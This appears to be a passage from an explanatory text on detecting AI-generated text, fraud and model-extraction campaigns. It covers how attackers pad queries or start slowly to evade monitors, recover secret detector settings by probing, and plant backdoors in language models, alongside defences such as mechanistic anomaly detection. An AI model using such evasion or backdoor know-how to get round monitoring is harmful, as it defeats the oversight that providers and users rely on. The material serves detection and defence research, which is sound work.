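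Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested how these rules affect detection by people and by software. They generated text with GPT-2 and trained a classifier for each rule on 250,000 machine-written excerpts and 250,000 human ones. Each classifier was a version of BERT, a language model suited to analysing text. The human excerpts came from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training data, so the classifiers couldn't succeed just by recognising a difference in genre.

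University students judged 150 human excerpts and 50 from each rule, after discussing ten examples as a group. This table gives the accuracy on excerpts of 192 tokens, where guessing would score 50%:

| Sampling rule | Students | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 40 most likely tokens | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| All tokens | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the classifier. With only 50 machine-written excerpts per sampling rule, the smaller differences in the students' results could be due to chance.

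Top-k text is unusual in having too few rare words. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of it, whereas in human text it took at least the 1,100 most common tokens to reach that share. A reader who examines a top-k passage word by word finds nothing wrong, because each word is likely in its context.

Suppose rare words make up 6% of human text and 3% of machine text. A 200-word passage then contains about 12 rare words if a person wrote it and about 6 if a machine did. If the words occur independently, a program that labels every passage with eight or fewer rare words as machine-written will be right about 85% of the time. To tell the passages apart the same way, a human reviewer would have to notice that about six rare words were missing.

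Results from a classifier that only counted words support this explanation. The classifier was right 79% of the time on top-k text but only 60% on nucleus text. BERT did better on both, so word counts were not the only useful difference.

Individual passages also show that people and software used different cues. One GPT-2 passage called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital. The students recognised it as machine-written, but the classifier did not. A fluent passage about art academies fooled the students but not the classifier. The students also mistook some human writing for machine text because conversion from web pages had damaged its formatting.

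The classifier's advantage depended on training with text sampled the same way as the text it was judging. One trained on top-k excerpts was right only 57% of the time on nucleus-sampled text and 44% of the time, worse than guessing, on text sampled from all tokens. Accuracy also varied widely among people, from about 50% for untrained paid online workers to at least 85% for the best students. The students averaged 71%.

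This trade-off arose partly because GPT-2 often chose badly among unlikely words. Removing those words made the text more convincing to readers but distorted its statistics. A better model can keep rare words and still make sense, so it may be able to deceive both people and software. Dugan and colleagues cite tests in which people could not distinguish text by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, from human writing. Accuracy was only about 55% even after people were trained.

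### Human writing that detectors mistake for machine text

People can also unintentionally write text that statistically resembles machine writing. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) found this in essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Of the 91 original essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. As described earlier, using ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary cut the average false-positive rate from 61.3% to 11.6%.

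The detectors' average false-positive rate was about 5% on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups of writers differed in age and the test they took, as well as in first language. Liang and colleagues therefore also had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, after which the detectors flagged 57% of them.

The detectors may have been right to flag the simplified essays, because ChatGPT had rewritten the text. The enriched TOEFL essays are stronger evidence of a flaw in the detectors, which were less likely to flag those essays after AI was used on them.

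The same weakness let machine-written text pass as human. At least one detector initially caught all 31 college admission essays that ChatGPT had written. After ChatGPT rewrote them in more literary language, no detector caught more than 13%. Liang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge these essays, and an admissions officer might find the elaborate wording suspicious.

### Whether the bias remains

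In 2026, Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the same two collections. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. They chose Plagramme because it performed well in an informal comparison, so other detectors may do worse. Its scores barely correlated with the essays' perplexity, so something other than perplexity must have caused the remaining errors.

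The researchers found no consistent bias against non-native speakers in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% by native-speaking pupils, in samples of 100. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but misspellings make it less so. In Czech, which has many word endings to get wrong, the misspellings had the greater effect, so the non-native essays were harder to predict on average.

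In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared manuscripts before and after professional editing to control for differences between writers. They ran 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used.

Human editing made one detector, MAGE, flag fewer of these manuscripts and another, LastDE+, flag more. The paper's tables give different sizes for both changes but the same directions. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The test used each detector's standard settings, so a very high false-positive rate may come from a badly placed threshold. A false-positive rate near zero doesn't show that a detector works, because a program that never flags anything would also have one.

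Predictability can't explain every difference in flag rates between groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran an old detector for GPT-2 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of comparable posts from general forums. Less predictable posts were less likely to be flagged, and the posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable on average, so predictability alone would have led the detector to flag them less often.

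A detector built for one kind of essay can be far more accurate. Yang Jiang, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, and colleagues built the near-perfect detectors mentioned earlier for the GRE, ETS's graduate admissions test. According to Schnell, they found no evidence that these detectors disadvantaged non-native speakers.

Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that such tests are easier to check because the essay questions and time limits are fixed and the organisation has many genuine answers for comparison. It can also generate a few hundred AI essays for each question and check whether a candidate's essay overlaps substantially with them. This works only if there are few questions and the organisation knows them in advance. Hao, who also works at ETS, warns that no general method reliably identifies essays that combine human and machine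 writing.

AI editing can also make detectors more likely to flag a text, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues found. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, discuss an experiment in which AI edited letters to a dermatology journal to improve their readability. Detectors flagged 75% to 85% of the edited letters, whatever the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that 97% to 100% of the original letters had passed as human, and criticise the experiment for treating authors at American institutions as native speakers.

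### People and detectors on current text, images and voices

Readers who know what AI text looks like can be much better at identifying it than the students who judged GPT-2. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked such people to judge 300 articles. The majority vote of five experienced users was wrong about one article. The group did better than most of the detectors tested, including on text paraphrased or altered to seem more human.

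These readers noticed words that AI models overuse, so people can learn some of the frequencies that detectors measure. But they also judged originality, clarity and formality. The result came from a vote among carefully chosen readers, so it is weak evidence of how well a teacher who rarely uses AI would do when reading each essay alone.

Most people do worse with images and voices. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers from an online quiz. Players told real images from AI-generated ones 62% of the time, and did better with portraits than with landscapes. Microsoft reported that a detector it was developing was right more than 95% of the time.

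In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played listeners AI copies of real people's voices. Listeners recognised a copied voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, and thought the copy and the original belonged to the same person about 80% of the time.

To find how often the same image deceives both a person and a detector, researchers have to compare both verdicts on each image. Average accuracy isn't enough. If people miss 40% of false images and a detector misses 5%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

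### Reviewing flagged items or everything

A company can combine software and people by having a reviewer read only the items that the software flags. If the detector catches 90% of harmful items and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, together they catch

$$0.9\times0.8=72\%.$$

Alternatively, both can examine every item, and the company can investigate whatever either of them flags. A harmful item then escapes only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, they catch

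$$1-(0.1\times0.2)=98\%.$$

The higher detection rate requires more work and produces more false alarms. Suppose there are 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are false, and the false-positive rate is 5% for the detector and 10% for the reviewer. With independent errors, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Invoices a person reads | False invoices caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
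|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Reviewer reads flagged invoices | 585 | 72 | about 50 | 59% |
| Both examine everything | 10,000 | 98 | about 1,436 | 6% |

Reviewing only flagged invoices removes most false alarms but can't catch anything the detector missed. Of the four invoices at the start of this section, it would stop only the stationery invoice. The accountant would never see the snow-clearing invoice and would approve the repairs invoice despite the flag. If the detector and the accountant both examined every invoice, and either could reject it, only the consulting invoice would get through.

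An attacker who can evade the detector succeeds every time if a person reads only flagged items, but only 20% of the time if that person reads everything and still recognises 80% of false invoices.

The company could also have the reviewer read a random 5% of the invoices that the detector passes. This would add about 471 invoices to the reviewer's work and catch only 0.4 false ones on average, but over many months it would show what kinds of fraud the detector misses.

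### When people and detectors make the same mistakes

The figures of 72% and 98% assume that the reviewer is no more likely to miss an item if the detector misses it. In general, let $m_D$ and $m_R$ be the shares of harmful items that the detector and the reviewer miss, and let $j$ be the share that both miss. Then

$$\text{caught if a person reads only flagged items}=1-m_D-m_R+j,$$

$$\text{caught if both examine everything}=1-j.$$

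If the errors are independent, $j$ is $0.1\times0.2=0.02$. If the reviewer also misses everything that the detector misses, $j$ rises to 0.1. Examining everything then catches only 90%, the same as the detector alone. But reviewing only flagged items catches 80% instead of 72%, because the reviewer misses fewer of the items that the detector flagged.

A detector and a reviewer can miss the same items because some items are hard for both. In the study by Ippolito and colleagues, both the students and the classifiers did worse on shorter excerpts. Suppose half of all harmful items are long and half are short. The detector catches all the long ones and 80% of the short ones, while the reviewer catches 95% and 65%. Their averages are still 90% and 80%. Even if their errors are independent among items of the same length, 3.5% of harmful items get past both, instead of the 2% expected if their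 errors were independent across all harmful items.

The GPT-2 experiment roughly indicates how much student and classifier errors overlap. The students and classifiers gave the same answer on 61% to 70% of excerpts, depending on the classifier. Given their accuracy rates, independent errors would produce agreement of about 61% to 67%. Their errors therefore seem to have overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, if at all. Two students agreed with each other 59% of the time on average, which is also what independent errors would produce.

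Dugan and colleagues found that their best players agreed with each other more, and suggest that these players made similar mistakes. But people who are usually right also agree more often, because they give the same correct answers.

A reviewer who sees the detector's score before deciding may repeat its mistakes. Schnell describes an instructor whose detector labels an essay "98% AI-generated". The instructor might take this as a 98% chance that the student used AI, but the figure could be the share of sentences that resemble AI text, or a score that only looks like a probability. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score could reduce this influence.

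An attacker can also make the detector and the reviewer miss the same items by choosing ones that deceive both. For example, a fraudulent consulting invoice can have a normal price and a believable description. A detection rate measured on ordinary fraud doesn't predict how often such an invoice will pass.

### When reviewers rarely see a real case

A reviewer's detection rate can also depend on how common harmful items are. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, 2013) examines this effect in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

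The radiologists may also have been more careful in the later session because they knew it was a test. Reviewing fraud or AI-written text could affect people differently from reviewing medical scans, but someone who finds nothing in hundreds of items may likewise become quicker to dismiss the next one.

In the example with 10,000 invoices, 1% of all invoices are false, but 15% of the flagged ones are. A reviewer who reads only flagged invoices therefore gets more practice with false ones. This benefit disappears when harmful items are extremely rare, as in the earlier network example, where only about one alarm in 1,100 was real.

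A reviewer's misses also do more damage when the reviewer reads only flagged items. With a detector that catches 90% of cases, a rise in the reviewer's miss rate from 12% to 30% lowers the combined detection rate from 79% to 63%. If the detector and reviewer each examine every item independently, the combined rate falls only from 98.8% to 97%. A company can counter this by mixing known false invoices into the reviewer's work, which makes real cases more familiar and lets the company measure how many the reviewer misses.

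## Evidence that is harder to imitate

The false consulting invoice is normal in every feature that the software and the accountant examine, so a stricter threshold would not catch it. The defender needs information that the attacker has not matched, such as how an input relates to other inputs or what an outside witness knows about it.

### Accounts that act together

A competitor can copy a language model by sending it many prompts and training a smaller model on the answers (distillation). To avoid notice, the competitor can spread the prompts over many accounts so that each looks like an ordinary customer's. The AI company Anthropic reported a case in 2026 with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a provider could detect such a campaign from the queries alone.

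The tests used WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each internet address as an account. In each simulated attack, 50 attacker accounts replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week. None sent more queries than a typical customer. The monitor summarises each account $a$ as a list of numbers $y_a$ that measure how its topics differ from the previous four weeks' traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ in the same way and compares the group's score with a threshold based on past weeks.

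The attacker can pad each account with ordinary queries. In the weeks that Khilar used to develop the monitor, padding cut the detection rate from 85% to between 21% and 24%.

In a small example, two attacking accounts each differ from normal traffic by 4 units towards mathematics, and a harmless customer differs by 5 units towards cooking. The monitor looks for the direction with the largest sum of squared differences. The sum is $4^2+4^2=32$ for mathematics and $5^2=25$ for cooking, so the monitor examines the attackers. If half the attackers' queries are ordinary, their differences shrink to 2 units each and the sum for mathematics falls to $2^2+2^2=8$, so the monitor examines the harmless customer instead.

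Padding makes the differences smaller but leaves their direction unchanged. Khilar's repair therefore ignores their size. It subtracts the week's average from every account and then compares each pair of accounts by

$$R_{ab}=\frac{y_a^\top y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert},\qquad R_{aa}=0.$$

$R_{ab}$ is 1 if two accounts differ from normal traffic in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Setting $R_{aa}$ to 0 prevents one customer with a strong interest from dominating the search. If we ignore the week's average, the two attackers in the example have a similarity of 1 with or without padding, and the cook is not similar to any other account. Real padding also adds random variation, which lowers the similarity.

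Khilar then fixed every setting and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks. The table gives the share of weeks in which each activity set off an alarm:

| Activity | Original monitor | Repaired monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with maths prompts from a dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same attack, half padding | 0% | 57% |
| Attack with real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 0% | 4% |
| Harmless maths testing from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
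| Harmless maths testing from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The repaired monitor caught 46% to 48% of padded campaigns in the development weeks. In the later weeks it caught 50% to 96%, depending on the choice of accounts and how the monitor represented text.

It also flagged customers who were testing the model on school maths problems, because it detects accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their reason. A reviewer would have to find out who owns the accounts.

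Attacks that used real users' prompts were the hardest to detect. The repaired monitor's score separated weeks with this attack from ordinary weeks with an AUROC of 0.97, but only 4% of the attacks exceeded the threshold. Accounts built from randomly chosen real prompts also had high scores, so part of the separation probably came from how the simulation assembled accounts.

Some attackers don't have to choose prompts at all, because they resell access and forward their own customers' requests. Khilar cites one such relay, also reported by Anthropic, that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If the forwarded requests have the same joint distribution as those of some ordinary group of customers, a monitor must flag both equally often. With a false-positive rate $\alpha$, and an ordinary group of this kind present in a share $\pi$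 of weeks,

$$\text{detection rate}\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can detect the relay at most 5% of the time. Khilar did not simulate relays, and a real one might differ from ordinary customers, for example by mixing several people's conversations in one account.

The simulations also favoured the monitor because the attacker owned 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas an attacker with 50 accounts among 100,000 customers would own 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor combined a low false-positive rate with a useful detection rate. The attacking accounts would still have scored above the threshold as a group, but the monitor no longer identified that group.

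Information from outside the queries could help a monitor find an attacker's accounts. When the monitor started with 30% of the accounts, which a provider might identify from payment records, it found 96% to 100% of them. The test was optimistic because it assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and set the threshold using the test data.

An attacker can also start slowly, so that the campaign becomes part of the history the monitor uses to set its threshold. In the later weeks, this tactic reduced the repaired monitor's detection rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar advises providers to keep old copies of the history that later traffic cannot change.

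### Features that the attacker does not know

A mimicry attack is harder to design if the attacker does not know what the detector measures. *Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006) applied this idea to network packets. Its detector stores every short byte sequence that occurs in normal traffic. If a packet contains $T$ sequences and $N$ of them are new, its anomaly score is $N/T$. With five-byte sequences, the detector caught every attack in the main tests at a false-positive rate of about 0.006%.

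The researchers also tested a worm designed to evade PAYL, the detector that counts byte frequencies. They padded its packets with web addresses from the target site, which contain only familiar sequences. The packets still had to carry the attack code, so at least 15% of the sequences in each one were new. Anagram detected every version. But an attacker who can add more padding can lower the score. A packet with 150 new sequences out of 1,000 scores 0.15, and adding 2,000 familiar ones would reduce the score to 0.05.

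To make padding less reliable, Anagram can divide each packet into two parts according to a secret random pattern. It scores each part separately and keeps the higher score:

$$s=\max_i \frac{N_i}{T_i}.$$

If all 150 new sequences fall in the same half of the 1,000, that half scores 0.30. The attacker doesn't know where the divisions are, so they have to pad the packet until every possible part looks normal. Scoring the parts separately had about the same average false-positive rate as scoring whole packets, though the rate varied more from one pattern to another. A version of PAYL with a separate model for each part also stopped the mimicry attack, but it needed much more computing.

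An attacker might still send one instruction per packet and fill the rest with normal data. To catch this, Wang and colleagues would have to lower the threshold until the detector flagged 10% to 25% of all packets. They suggest sending flagged packets to a slower server that watches for harmful effects, instead of blocking them. If that server takes 20% longer and handles 10% of the traffic, the average response time rises by only 2%. The server also provides new evidence by showing what a packet does when a program processes it.

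The secret pattern protects Anagram only while it stays secret. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) shows that an attacker who can send test inputs to the detector for a short time can recover the pattern. Evasion is then easier than if the detector had never used a secret pattern. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

Any detector that reveals its decisions also reveals something about its settings. A yes-or-no response provides at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least 20 responses to identify one pattern among a million. An attacker who can automate the inputs can easily send 20. The defender can hide the decisions or change the pattern often, but an attacker may still infer a decision from whether the attack worked.

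In *KIDS*, Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) tried to prevent mimicry by making packet analysis depend on a secret key. The system is still vulnerable to mimicry, because an attacker who can observe its responses can recover the key with a small number of queries.

Randomness can also protect the evidence that a detector reads from a running program. When one function calls another, the program stores a return address that records where to continue afterwards. The stored addresses show which functions led to a system call. Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (2004), measured how much this evidence restricts an attacker who wants to create a hidden administrator account. They searched for the shortest sequence of system calls that would create the account without causing an anomaly.

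For one version of the Apache web server, the attacker needed 28 calls if the detector checked return addresses and remembered one previous call. If the detector remembered two, no undetected sequence existed. Checking the addresses added less than 6% to the time of a test computation. But a hijacked program can write to the memory that holds its return addresses, and researchers showed on a small example program that an attacker can forge them.

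Gao and colleagues therefore suggest placing the program's functions at random addresses, so that the attacker does not know which values to forge. Shuffling the functions forces the attacker to discover each address separately, whereas if the whole program is shifted by one random amount, the attacker only has to discover that amount. But code already running inside the program may be able to read the addresses from memory. They expect the shuffling to make the attack longer and more complicated, but not impossible.

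### Evidence from outside the input

A secret feature still comes from data that the attacker supplies. An auditor can instead ask someone who has no reason to lie, such as the department that supposedly hired a consultant. Suppose false consulting invoices have the same distribution as real ones in amount, supplier and description, giving a total variation distance (TV) of 0 on those features. If departments confirm 90% of real invoices and 5% of false ones, the TV on their answers is 0.85. Flagging every unconfirmed invoice would catch 95% of the false ones at a false-positive rate of 10%.

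To pass, the fraudster now needs an accomplice in the department or a way to intercept the auditor's message. Intercepting it may be easy if the auditor uses a telephone number printed on the invoice. Like a protected sensor in a power grid, confirmation only helps if the attacker can't alter it.

Confirming every record is expensive, so auditors often check a sample. In the lending audits, the company could search for a sample that passed. If the auditor draws the sample, the company would have to falsify the full data instead. When a share $q$ of the records is false and the auditor checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is approximately

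$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 2% of the records are false, an auditor who checks a random sample of 100 will find at least one false record 87% of the time, assuming the auditor recognises a false record on checking it. The company also has to submit the full list of records before the draw, and the auditor has to confirm that the list is complete, because a record missing from it cannot be sampled.

Sampling invoices at random is a poor way to find a single large fraud. If one invoice out of 2,000 is false, a sample of 100 includes it only 5% of the time. But if that invoice is for 50,000 euros and all the invoices total 2 million, the auditor can pick 100 individual euros at random and check the invoices they belong to. This method finds the false invoice 92% of the time.

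Signed records preserve evidence from when a file was created. The creator's software digitally signs the file and its recorded history with a secret key, and anyone can later check that neither has changed. An imitator would need the key or a device that signs false material. For example, a camera could validly sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. Schnell explains that a signature does not prove the recorded history is true or complete.

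A missing signature is also weak evidence of a fake while most genuine work is unsigned. If only 5% of genuine photographs are signed, rejecting every unsigned photograph would give a false-positive rate of 95%. Watermarks mark machine-made text instead, so an imitator can avoid them by using a model that doesn't add one.

For written work, Schnell suggests keeping drafts, notes and lists of sources, although a writer can manipulate some of these too. Proof of authorship may not settle a dispute either, because a student can write an essay and still use help that the rules prohibit.

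A teacher can also question the student. A finished essay provides the same evidence no matter how often a detector reads it. Schnell contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with an unseen respondent and can follow up on any answer. Let $\pi$ now stand for a strategy for choosing questions, and let $P^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ be the distributions of the conversation with a genuine author and with an imitator. If both are equally likely at the start, the earlier formula for the smallest average error becomes

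$$R_{\text{best}}=\frac12\left[1-\sup_\pi \mathrm{TV}(P^\pi,Q^\pi)\right].$$

The interrogator can look for questions that maximise the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and imitated answers. Students who wrote an essay and students who only read it may summarise it equally well, in which case asking for a summary gives a TV of 0. If 80% of the writers and 20% of the readers can explain why the essay uses a particular example, asking for that explanation gives a TV of 0.6. The smallest possible average error is then 20%, compared with 50% for the summary.

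In an interview, a student who didn't write the essay would have to prepare for every question that might be asked, but some will succeed by studying the essay carefully. Honest students may also do badly because of time pressure or because they find it hard to speak about their work. An interview tests what the student understands now, which may matter more to a teacher than who wrote the essay.

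A provider of language models can similarly experiment on suspicious accounts. In simulations, Khilar slowed down a flagged group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checked whether the group's work moved to other accounts. The provider chooses the weeks, so an attacker can't distort the comparison by changing past traffic. The test caught every simulated campaign that moved its work in response. But it also flagged a harmless team in 82% to 98% of runs when the team's software switched accounts automatically. The experiment lasted twelve weeks, and it would also slow down any legitimate customers among the flagged accounts.

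### Whether a model answered for the usual reasons

Defenders who run a machine learning model themselves can also examine what happens inside it. An attacker might plant a backdoor in an image classifier by training it to label any picture containing a small checkerboard as "aeroplane". The classifier also gives this label to real aeroplanes, so the label alone doesn't reveal the backdoor.

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model reached its output for the usual reasons. The defender collects trusted inputs, learns how the model normally processes them, and flags inputs that the model processes differently. To evade this check, an input has to produce normal processing inside the model as well as a normal output. The defender doesn't need to understand the processing completely or know in advance what a backdoor would look like.

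Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained both models to answer correctly if a prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 others such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested them on harder questions with other names of both types.

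The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. It used the models' activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. On questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, its AUROC was still 0.93 and 0.81, so it was not just recognising wrong answers. But this detector could also learn from the unlabelled test questions, which would not be available to a detector that has to catch the first anomaly that appears.

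Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task. Tasks that were hard for one method tended to be hard for the others, so combining the methods might not help much.

Johnston and colleagues also found that the choice of names affected the results. An earlier version of the test used only "Alice" and "Bob", and it was easier for the detectors on most tasks. "Bob" was not in the detectors' training data, so they may have reacted to the unfamiliar name instead of the faulty reasoning.

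Attackers have also evaded detectors that use internal activations, which led Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, to look for a different signal. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and observe which answers become less certain together. If the changes that weaken the model's recognition of ordinary aeroplanes also weaken its answer for a new picture, the two answers probably depend on the same mechanism. With $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$, the anomaly score of a new input $x$ is

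$$s(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_w\bigl[\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr].$$

Here $w$ is the changed weights and $\hat y$ is the model's original answer to $x$. The loss $\ell$ rises as the model becomes less certain, and the correlation measures how closely two losses rise and fall together. A backdoored answer should have a low correlation with the trusted inputs and therefore a high anomaly score. For images, the researchers average the correlations within each class and use the highest average, because a normal image of an aeroplane only needs to resemble other images of aeroplanes.

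One argument is that a hidden backdoor has to use parts of the model that have little effect on normal inputs. Otherwise it would make ordinary answers worse, and routine testing would probably expose it.

The method had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven kinds of backdoor attack and four image datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it loses accuracy on clean images. On language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every kind of backdoor tested. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the method can detect adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs.

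In both studies, researchers trained the behaviour into the models because models that develop abnormal reasoning on their own are not readily available for testing. The trusted inputs also have to cover the model's normal ways of reaching an answer, since a legitimate method that none of these inputs triggers may look anomalous.

### How to test a defence

Evaluators should test detectors with adaptive attacks, as Carlini and Wagner did. The failures of Anagram and KIDS suggest that the attacker should be able to query the detector. If the detector keeps learning from new data, the attacker should also be able to influence that data, as in Khilar's slow campaigns. Where possible, evaluators can search exhaustively for an attack that passes the detector, as Gao and colleagues did for most of their programs.

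Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Khilar set several monitors to give false alarms in 1% of the development weeks. The original monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, and it caught 93% of the maths campaigns. A test using the maximum mean discrepancy caught 60%, but its false-alarm rate was 11.6%. After Khilar adjusted both thresholds to give a rate of exactly 1%, the original monitor caught 80% and the discrepancy test caught 58%.

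Evaluators also need enough independent data to measure a low false-positive rate. Khilar found no false alarms in 960 samples of ordinary traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, and those from the same week resemble each other. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 12% would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 24 independent weeks, because $0.88^{24}\approx0.05$. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 weeks without an alarm.

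A detector's final test should be on data that was not used to design it. One of Khilar's monitors detected 36% to 42% of padded campaigns in the development weeks but none in the later weeks. Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed.

Finally, evaluators have to check that an attack still works after the attacker alters it to pass the detector. If 90% of altered attacks pass but only 30% of those still work, the attacker succeeds 27% of the time. If only 50% pass but 80% of those still work, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time.

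Khilar measured the harm by training a small language model on the answers from each campaign and testing it on 400 school maths problems. With 3,000 queries from an easily detected campaign, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points. Replacing half the queries with padding reduced the gain by 2.8 points. The most effective campaign that evaded every detector raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% of the 10.4-point gain.

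These figures come from one small model and two training runs per campaign, and the gain of 4.4 points amounts to about 18 problems. How much the attacker lost by evading detection also depended on what the attacker's model could already do. Another model that already had the maths skills gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts, mainly by learning the expected answer format. Padded prompts worked just as well for that model.
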